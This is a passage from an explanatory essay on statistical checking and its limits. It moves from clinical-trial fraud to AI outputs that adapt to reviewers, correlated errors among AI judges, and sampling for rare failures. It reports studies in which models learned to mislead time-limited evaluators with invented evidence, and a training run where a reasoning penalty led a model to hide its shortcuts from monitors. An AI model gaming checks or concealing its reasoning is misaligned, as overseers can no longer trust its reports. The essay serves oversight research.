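The studies were also too small to compare how well each method prevents fraud. If one site in 100 fabricates patients, the 156 sites that ADAMON audited would include one or two such sites on average, with a 21% chance of including none. That is too few to show which kind of monitoring prevents fraud better, even if the auditors recognized every forgery.

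ADAMON's sites knew that auditors would come, but the researchers didn't tell them which kind of monitoring they would get. A site tempted to cheat therefore had reason to be careful in either group. Under routine risk-based monitoring, a site may face no such audit and may learn how few records the monitors verify. ADAMON also excluded high-risk trials. Its lighter method still included a check that patients existed, so its results don't support dropping that check.

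Random copying errors and fabrication can also affect a trial's conclusions differently. If a site invents data without regard to which treatment each patient was assigned, the treatments will look more alike than they are. In the stroke trial, leaving out the fraudulent site hardly changed the result. But in a safety study such as Ketek's, this false similarity can hide harm, and unreported side effects make a drug look safer.

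The evidence on errors is a good reason to stop verifying every entry, and sponsors probably lose little protection against skilled forgery by doing so. They may lose more if they also cut site visits. At the Alabama practice, visiting monitors saw that the signature on a consent form didn't match the one in the patient's chart, and that several patients enrolled with a flare-up of chronic bronchitis had no history of bronchitis in their records.

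## Optimization that adapts to a check without intent

The doctor who invented patients and the accountants who split up false entries were trying to deceive someone, but a check can fail just as badly when nobody is trying to defeat it. Suppose an AI model drafts reports for a company, and 2% of its drafts have a flaw that makes reviewers rate them above sound ones, such as a confident conclusion that the data don't support. If the company publishes a draft at random, 2% of its reports are flawed. If it generates 50 drafts for each report and publishes the highest-rated one, the report is flawed whenever at least one of the 50 has the flaw. The probability of that is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

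The model writes the same drafts as before, the reviewers rate them honestly, and the company only wants better reports. This is still adaptation, because the defects in the published reports depend on the checking rule. If the same reviewers checked a random sample of the published reports, they would rate the flawed ones highly again.

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly training or selection favours outputs that score well on a check. Here it grows with the number of drafts. To include ordinary mistakes, suppose another 20% of drafts have a visible flaw, which reviewers rate below sound work. With *n* drafts, the published report has the hidden flaw with probability 1 − 0.98^*n*, since one draft with that flaw is enough, and the visible flaw with probability 0.2^*n*, since every draft must have it.

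| Drafts per report | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Either flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 18% | 18% |
| 50 | almost 0% | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | almost 0% | 98% | 98% |

Selecting from a few drafts helps a lot, but with 13 or more, the company would do better to publish the first one. It wouldn't learn this from its reviewers, because the visible flaws would disappear and the ratings would go up.

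### Selection, training and revised prompts

Selecting among candidates does not change the model, so if the company went back to publishing first drafts, the rate of hidden flaws would immediately return to 2%.

Training on review scores changes the model, making it more likely with each round to produce the kind of output that scored well. If a round doubles the odds of the hidden flaw, its rate rises from 2% to 57% after six rounds and 95% after ten. Nearly every first draft then has the flaw, even if the reviews stop. The model doesn't need to know that reviewers exist. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, call a model "incentivized" toward a behavior only in the sense that the training signal makes the behavior more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

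People can have the same effect by revising their prompts. An employee asks a model for a difficult analysis and keeps rewriting the prompt until a reviewer approves the result. Perhaps 3% of attempts are right, 2% are wrong in a way the reviewer misses, and 95% are visibly wrong. If she submitted only one attempt, the reviewer would approve a wrong analysis 2% of the time. If she keeps trying until one passes, two out of five approved analyses are wrong. On an easy task, where 90% of attempts are right and the reviewer still misses 2%, about one in 46 approved analyses would be wrong. Unless she keeps her failed attempts, the reviewer can't tell how many she made. She may also share the prompt that passed, and her colleagues then get the same persuasive mistakes.

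### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a Goodhart effect as optimization that makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and distinguishes four kinds. For the company, the goal is a sound report and the proxy is the rating.

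A *regressional* effect occurs because a high rating is partly luck. Suppose a rating is the draft's quality plus a random error, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of 50 drafts has a rating about 3.2 above average, but its quality is only about 1.6 above average, so it is good, but not as good as its rating suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

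In an *extremal* effect, the proxy works over the usual range and fails beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The best-of-50 example is also extremal, because ratings identify bad drafts well enough but the very highest ratings go to flawed ones.

The damage depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of quality and error. With normally distributed errors, the effect is weak, as in the calculation above. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, so that very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, rating and quality are negatively correlated among the top-rated items. A few hundred ordinary ratings may not be enough to tell which case applies.

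A *causal* effect comes from acting on something that merely accompanies quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better because informative answers are longer. An automated rater can learn to favor length, and selecting answers by its ratings then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, an employee who adds "sound authoritative" to her prompt may get answers that sound more authoritative but are no better.

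An *adversarial* effect requires another agent with goals of its own. In the simplest case, the agent knows how the checker will use the measure and acts on that knowledge, as HealthSouth's accountants did. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection pressure, so both can affect a checker who faces no strategic agent. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe "cobra effects", named after a reward for dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them. The employee's case is similar if her bonus depends on approvals, even when she believes every analysis she submits.

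### The argument that strong search acts like an adversary

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a powerful search poses much the same problem as an enemy. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the AI risk research institute MIRI, is a fictional dialogue in which a security expert describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. About 10^2400 inputs are possible, and 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Random testing at a billion inputs per second wouldn't find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might. The expert adds that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part".

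Applied to a check on AI output, the argument has four premises:

1. Some defective outputs score higher on the check than sound ones.
2. Such outputs are rare, so random tests seldom reveal them and nobody corrects the check.
3. Training or selection favours outputs by their score and takes no separate account of their quality.
4. The search is wide enough to reach some of the rare outputs.

If all four are true, the surviving outputs will be concentrated where the check misses defects, as if someone who knew its weaknesses had put them there.

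The first premise is hard to deny when reviewers have limited time. The second fails for common flaws, because reviewers can learn to spot them. The third holds for the simplest training, though developers can add other constraints. Whether the fourth holds depends on the kind of search.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* extends the argument to AI systems smarter than people. A commenter on that page accepts as cautious the assumption that a maximizer might maximize very well, but finds it much more speculative to assume that impressive training may produce a malicious superintelligence. The four premises require only the first assumption.

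Quintin Pope objects to the whole comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that training doesn't involve adversaries as much as computer security does, and that it has more in common with raising children, which nobody approaches with a security mindset. He has a point about foresight, since an attacker may accept a lower score today to avoid suspicion, while a training process that simply favours high scores doesn't plan ahead. But that process will still favour an overconfident report over a modest one if reviewers rate it higher, which is all premise 3 requires.

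In the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, one participant argues that developers should avoid building powerful adversarial optimizers. Developers would then need very low failure rates, but not security against an opponent. Another participant replies that Yudkowsky shares this aim and considers achieving it the hard part.

### Weak search and checks kept out of training

If only one draft in a million has the hidden flaw, the best of 50 drafts will have it in about one report out of 20,000, so selection this weak is very different from an adversary. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that typical outputs generally avoid extremal effects, while "optimizing too hard" leads away from what is typical. No feasible number of random drafts would turn up a flaw as rare as the bad inputs in Yudkowsky's example.

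Training can reach rarer flaws than selection can because it builds on partial success. If reviewers slightly prefer a slightly overconfident report, one round of training makes the reports a bit more confident, and the next round starts from there. But this works only if each step raises the score. Some flaws may fool a reviewer only when ten unusual features occur together, with no gain from any nine of them. An attacker can work out such a combination by thinking about the check, but training will probably never find it. The comparison with an adversary is therefore strongest for flaws that come in degrees, such as overconfidence, excess length or flattery. It would extend to flaws that depend on such combinations if the model could reason about how reviewers will score its work.

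Checks that play no part in training or selection are a harder test for the argument. Suppose the company also has an expert who recalculates the figures in a few published reports, and nobody uses her findings to choose drafts. An adversary who knew about her would try to fool her too, but selection by the reviewers' ratings does not directly favor drafts that would fool her. If she recognizes the hidden flaw 90% of the time in ordinary drafts, she should recognize it about as often in published reports. With 64% of reports flawed, the chance that ten random reports all look sound to her is about one in 5,000, so she would quickly discover a problem that the reviewers would never find.

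This protection weakens if the expert has the same blind spots as the reviewers. It also weakens if developers use the separate check to decide when to stop trying. Suppose 80% of training runs produce a bad model, and the check catches 90% of bad models and passes all good ones. If developers retrain until a model passes, then out of every 100 runs, 20 good models and 8 bad ones would pass, so 29% of the models they release are bad. (A model that recognizes tests can defeat a separate check in another way.)

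### Google's accidental penalty

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to check whether a model took an improper shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

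A monitor who read only the reasoning might have attributed the whole 61% to better behavior. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and the training signal didn't distinguish between the two. Nobody at Google wanted a less candid model. The model may have concealed its shortcuts deliberately, but the figures can be explained without that, since penalizing certain sentences makes them rarer regardless of intent.

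Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. This keeps the reasoning as a check outside training, but leaves some bad reasoning uncorrected.

### Training on human approval

An older experiment tried to measure the same kind of adaptation when the check is human judgment. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their ratings, and training then favours answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two small models, one to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and one to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

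For the programs, Wen and colleagues replaced the reward model with a simple rule. They had noticed that people usually tried two or three easy tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for the problem, 34 on average.

After the model was trained, evaluators approved 14 percentage points more of its programs and 6 to 9 points more of its answers, but correctness barely improved. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% when training used a reward model built for that task. The model had learned to invent evidence and argue consistently for false conclusions. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

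The training used neither the evaluators nor the full set of tests. The evaluators were still fooled, presumably because they had the same weaknesses as the training signal, but the full tests revealed the errors. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger, but it did no better than guessing on their own models.

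Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since found serious problems in the setup, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software cut each passage to 482 tokens, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The reward model received none of the passage. When they repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. After they supplied full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward.

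The replication covered only one of the three training setups and used no human evaluators. When the replicators cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy dropped, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. In the programming task, the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the replicators would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that people with little time can't check long passages either.

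The criticism makes the experiment weak evidence of how often well-run training misleads people. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that the incentive exists, and say that training on ordinary users' feedback has already had this effect in commercial systems. The experiment is still a fair example of adaptation without intent, because a reward model without access to the passage can't distinguish true answers from false ones and can only reward answers that sound right.

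### An auditor that learns too

A developer can also try to keep the check from standing still. Agarwal and colleagues train a *solver*, which answers questions, together with an *auditor*, which decides whether an answer needs a costly closer look. Ordinary training may have left the solver with a gain from giving plausible wrong answers, which they call Ω. An audited wrong answer earns the solver *r*_M instead of the usual *r*_A. The auditor earns *r*_catch for exposing a wrong answer, loses *r*_fp for challenging a good one, and pays *r*_audit for every audit. In the Nash equilibrium,

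share of good answers = (*r*_catch − *r*_audit) / (*r*_catch + *r*_fp)

audit rate = Ω / (*r*_A − *r*_M).

If the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 2 for a false alarm and loses 1 for each audit, 75% of answers are good. If Ω is 1 and the solver loses 5 when a wrong answer is audited, the audit rate is 20%. As in the inspection game, a harsher penalty for the solver reduces audits but leaves the share of wrong answers at 25%.

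The designer can set this equilibrium anywhere by choosing the rewards, but two models that learn gradually won't necessarily settle there. They can keep circling it, because fewer wrong answers make audits less worthwhile, and fewer audits make wrong answers advantageous again. Ω can also change during training. The designer's preferred outcome, good answers with no audits, isn't an equilibrium under any fixed rewards if Ω is above zero. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a controller change the rewards as the two models learn, to keep them close to that outcome.

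They tested this on programming problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards. The solver writes a program or declines. The auditor either writes one test meant to make the program fail or lets the program pass. After each of 80 rounds, the controller uses separate problems to estimate how good the results are, then picks one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. It favors sets that have worked well but keeps trying those whose effects are still uncertain.

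Agarwal and colleagues call a wrong program a hallucination if the solver submits it instead of declining. With their adaptive method, which changes the rewards, hallucinations fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all attempts and refusals. The best of the three methods with fixed rewards ended at 59.8%, so the adaptive method's final rate was 52% lower. One of the three trained only the solver, and the solver's improvement on the training problems didn't carry over to new ones.

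A solver can also lower its hallucination rate by declining more often. In a variant without an auditor, a reward for declining led the solver to decline almost every problem. The solver trained with the adaptive method didn't do this, and the programs it submitted were more often correct. But on 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it declined much more often and solved fewer problems overall than a solver trained with fixed rewards for correctness. Its hallucination rate was 57%, compared with 84% for the other solver. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

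They could also judge the results unusually reliably, because a computer can run a program against tests. For essays or legal advice, the controller would need a human or AI judge to estimate how good the answers are. Choosing the rewards that lead to the answers this judge scores highest would then again favor whatever the judge overrates.

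## Correlated failures in the output of one AI model

Suppose a hundred translators split the 10,000 documents in the earlier example. If one of them misunderstands a legal term, she gets it wrong in her 100 documents, while the other 99 translators mostly make different mistakes. If a single AI model translates everything, the same misunderstanding can spoil every document that contains the term. This can happen even if the model doesn't adapt to the check.

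The outputs of one model can share several causes of failure. They all come from the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so anything the model has learned wrongly can affect all of them. They often share a prompt, and an ambiguous instruction in it can mislead the model every time. They may also rely on the same tool or template, so if a currency converter uses last year's rates, every invoice that depends on it is wrong.

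For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 open models estimate 529 quantities and collected 2.5 million answers. In a typical model, 91% of the variance in the errors came from the average error on each question, which all of the model's answers to that question shared. The other 9% came from differences between answers to the same question. The prompt also affected the errors. Some models had answered under different versions of it, and in six models the answers from one run shared a further error that accounted for up to 11% of the variance.

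### Random samples and clustered samples

Correlated failures do not make a simple random sample from a finished batch less reliable. Suppose the 10,000 documents come from 500 prompts, with 20 documents each, and five of the prompts produced only defective documents, so the batch contains 100 defects. A reviewer who reads 300 documents at random has a 4.7% chance of missing all the defects, the same as if they were scattered across prompts, because the hypergeometric probability depends only on the number of defects and the sizes of the batch and sample. Her estimate of the defect rate is also still right on average.

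She may find it easier to pick 15 prompts at random and read all 20 documents from each. Every document still has a 3% chance of selection, so her estimate remains right on average, but it is much less precise. She has an 86% chance of missing all five bad prompts and seeing no defects. If she picks one, she sees at least 20 defects and estimates the rate at 6.7% or more, although the true rate is 1%.

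The documents are equally correlated in both cases, and only her sampling method differs. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites Abadie and colleagues for the general point that clustering depends on how researchers draw the sample and assign treatments, not on correlation alone.

### The design effect

The *design effect* is the factor by which correlation among sampled items inflates the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size it is approximately

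1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of items in each group (the cluster size) and *r* is the correlation within groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines *r* as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If *r* is 0, the grouping makes no difference. If *r* is 1, all items in a group are alike, and reading 20 of them is no better than reading one. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would carry as much information.

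Suppose the reviewer reads 300 outputs in groups of 20, and *r* is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so her 300 outputs give about as much information as 63 independent ones, and her confidence interval is about 2.2 times as wide as it would be with 300 independent outputs. If she finds no failures, she can rule out only failure rates above about 5% with 95% confidence, whereas 300 independent outputs would let her rule out rates above 1%.

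The 5% is an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this use of the effective sample size a heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. In the example, that model gives a limit of 2.6%. If most prompts never fail and the rest fail about a quarter of the time, the same correlation gives 4.3%. So 5% is cautious, but 1% is too low in either case.

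A clean sample also can't be used to estimate *r*, because outputs that all pass show no variation between groups. The reviewer has to estimate *r* from earlier batches or assume a value. The table shows how the effective size of a sample of 300 depends on *r*.

| Outputs read per prompt | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 250 | 167 | 100 |
| 20 | 154 | 63 | 29 |
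| 60 | 76 | 23 | 10 |

The middle column is realistic for at least one set of AI outputs. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each prompt and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Because of this correlation, its 2,400 answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones.

When groups differ in size, a reviewer can compute a clustered standard error directly from the scores, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests whose questions come in groups. With few groups, though, these standard errors tend to be too small, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups. The reviewer who picked 15 prompts would do better to pick many more and read one or two outputs from each.

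Correlation within prompts matters less in a comparison of two models. If both answer the same prompts, a hard prompt is hard for both, and much of its effect cancels out. *Who Gets Named* therefore makes no design-effect correction when it compares models.

Reports don't always give the numbers needed for these corrections. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and in one of the four cases the problem appeared in about half of them. The failure rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, but a reader can't work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

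### When the mix of tasks changes

An accurate estimate of the defect rate in one batch can be badly wrong for the next if the mix of documents changes. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of summaries and 10% of contracts. In a month with 9,000 summaries and 1,000 contracts, 1.45% of its documents are defective. If the next month brings 5,000 of each, the rate rises to 5.25%, although the model hasn't changed. An estimate of the first month's overall rate would miss this increase even with a larger sample.

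If the reviewer recorded the type of each document, she can calculate a failure rate for each type and reweight the rates for the new mix. This doesn't work for types she has never sampled. Kaur makes the same argument about safety tests. A clean result on one mix of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another mix, because the failures could all lie in tasks that the test hardly included. The two mixes can differ greatly. When Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

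A new prompt or model version can change a company's entire output at once, whereas a hundred translators rarely all change their habits on the same day. For predicting future work, 10,000 documents written under one prompt may therefore amount to a single cluster, however carefully the reviewer samples them.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Companies that can't read all of a model's output often have other AI models check it, sometimes several at a time. If each model is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a majority vote among nine should be more reliable than any one of them.

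*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula above gives a design effect of 4.1 for nine judges, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of 1,000 items, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.4 and 2.5 independent votes, and the best single judge did better than the panel.

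Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, whereas about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges were independent. Adding more judges of this kind could never bring the panel above 2.6 effective votes. Kohli also tried better ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, but the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap.

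People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes, and on a separate task with definite answers they were equivalent to 2.0. Human panels had an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8 on the same material. This comparison somewhat favors the human panels, because a mistake made by most people would count as the correct answer.

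Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with reference answers. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts. On the easier of two question sets, ten judgments by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model whose judgments were most correlated under the standard prompt, twenty judgments instead of ten would raise the equivalent number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

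Estimating a model's error rate from the consistency of its repeated judgments can also be misleading, because a model may accept the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. The usual statistical method assumes that the ten judgments are independent and treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy. This method underestimated the model's total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set.

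Discussion doesn't remove shared errors either. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, averaging the answers of 30 copies of a model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. Three rounds of debate among the copies reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their common error almost unchanged. Someone who saw only the final answers might have taken the agreement as evidence that they were accurate.

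Choosing reviewers from different companies is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kohli's nine judges are well behind current models, but this result gives little reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

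### Errors that author and reviewer share

The measured failure rate is too low if the reviewer tends to miss the errors that the author makes. Suppose 5% of a model's documents are defective, and an AI reviewer recognizes 40% of the defects and raises no false alarms. It will flag 2% of the documents. If reviewers like this one missed defects independently, two would together catch 64% of them and five would catch 92%. If they all miss the same defects, a hundred reviewers will still flag only 2% of the documents. Checking more documents would narrow the margin of error around the 2% estimate without moving it closer to 5%.

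Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overstatement was often largest for models from the judge's own company. The judge understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

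A reviewer can have a large blind spot for reasons other than shared errors. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) mentions reviewers that approve almost everything, and author models so capable that any weaker model has trouble seeing their remaining errors. A developer can separate these causes from shared errors with the test in *Verification Mirage* (2026), which hides who wrote each answer and compares how often a model accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts those of other models. Whatever the cause, training the author model on outputs the reviewer accepted can make the blind spot worse.

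A second reviewer of a different kind can catch some of the missed errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that same model caught 42.7% of them, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%, which still left more than 40% undetected. The experiment was small, and Song couldn't confirm that the records of the same-model reviews were unedited. The mixed pair also wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

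A more direct remedy is to have people check some of the items, preferably drawn at random, and use their findings to correct the estimate. In the settings where a model accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, Zhang and Martinez gave the method human labels for 10% of the items. The average error in the estimated share of right answers fell from 12 percentage points to about 3. A reviewer should expect a smaller improvement, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labeled items so that right and wrong answers appeared in roughly their true proportions, which a reviewer can't do in practice. The labels didn't help the method tell which of the remaining answers were wrong.

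### One find can expose a whole class

Shared causes also help the reviewer, because one defect can lead her to many others. In the lot with five bad prompts, she finds three defects on average when she reads 300 documents at random. If the defects were unrelated, she could correct those three but would know little about the other 97. But if she also reads the remaining documents from every prompt that produced a defect, she reads only about 43 more documents on average and finds about 46 defects in total. If all five prompts contain the same faulty instruction, she can search the prompts for it and find all 100 defects.

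Separately written programs can share faults. Some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by running several such programs and taking a majority vote, which works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption by having 27 students at two universities independently write a program for a simple anti-missile system. In a million random tests, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles.

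Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages from five agent systems running various models. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the failures had the same cause. The specification called for the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. A tester who noticed this in one program could have checked the same calculation in the other 47.

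Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed 10,469 tests and the worst group only 419, because a vote can overrule a mistake that only one member makes. Mistakes that most of the group share still get through. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when the same model had written all five.

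Nogueira and colleagues also read the code and found that programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault. A reviewer who finds a defect and searches only for documents that look wrong in the same way may therefore miss others with the same cause. She should first find out what caused the defect, then look for everything that cause could have affected.

As with any targeted check, she should leave the defects she finds in such a search out of her estimate of the defect rate and base it on the random 300 alone.

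## How many checks rare, costly failures require

A reviewer who reads 300 random documents will probably see a defect that occurs in 1% of them, but she has only a 3% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 documents. Even rarer failures can matter when a system is widely used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

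### The rule of three

Suppose each output fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* checks find no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this chance falls to about 5% when *np* reaches 3. A reviewer who finds no failures in *n* checks can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

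The table shows how many clean checks she needs to rule out a given rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | If she recognizes half of the failures | Reading time for the middle column, at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 60,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 6 million | 250,000 hours |

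The checks in the last row would take roughly 140 years of full-time reading. A single failure among the *n* checks raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so she would need over 50% more checks to rule out the same rate. If the outputs are correlated, she needs more checks than the table shows because of the design effect. If her sample is a large part of a finished lot, she needs fewer, and she can calculate the number with the nuclear inspectors' formula.

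### Missed failures and false alarms

If the reviewer's sensitivity is *s*, each check reveals a failure with probability *sp*, so she needs about 3/(*sp*) checks to rule out a failure rate of *p*. She can estimate *s* by having someone plant known defects in the work she reviews, but if she finds 10 of 20, her sensitivity could still be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If she assumes 27% to be safe, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 1,100 checks, compared with 600 at 50%. Planted defects may also be easier to spot than real ones.

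As failures get rarer, a larger share of a reviewer's alarms are false. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of failures and 1% of sound documents. In a million documents with a failure rate of 1%, she flags 9,000 failures and 9,900 sound documents, so nearly half of her alarms are real. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, she flags 90 failures and 9,999 sound documents, so fewer than one in 100 of her alarms is real.

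She can't estimate the failure rate from the number of alarms either. She flags 1.009% of the documents in the second case, and would flag 1% if there were no failures. To tell these rates apart, she would have to know her own false alarm rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point. In practice, someone has to examine every alarm more closely. A second reviewer with the same error rates would cut the 10,089 alarms to 81 real ones and about 100 false ones, if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent.

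### When it pays to check everything

Suppose a company releases AI-written answers, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, and checks a random 1% of them after release. It misses 99% of the dangerous answers. Even if it shuts the system down as soon as it finds one, an average of 99 others will have gone out unchecked. That may be acceptable if the company can undo the harm, for instance by refunding a customer. If the answer was a wrong dose that a patient has taken, the check can only help measure how often this happens. Checking a random 1% of answers before release would prevent at most 1% of the harm.

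Checking everything before release is worthwhile if *spD* is greater than *c*, where *D* is the harm from one failure and *c* is the cost of a check, including the false alarms it causes. Suppose a reading costs $5, the reviewer recognizes 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of sound documents, and each false alarm costs $50. Then *c* is about $5.50.

| Harm from one failure | Checking everything pays if the failure rate exceeds |
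|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 160 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 1.6 million |

If the documents all look equally risky, each check is equally worthwhile, so by this calculation a company should check either all of them or none. A company that reads a random 5% to catch failures is therefore checking too much or too little, although it may still need the sample to estimate the failure rate or to deter an agent that responds to checks.

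If an AI reviewer with the same error rates first screens every document for one cent each, and a person reads only what it flags, the cost falls to about six cents per document. If a failure does $100,000 of harm, checking every document is then worth the cost at failure rates above about 1 in 1.5 million. The screen still misses 10% of failures, so it isn't enough if a single failure would be catastrophic.

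### Aircraft software and driverless cars

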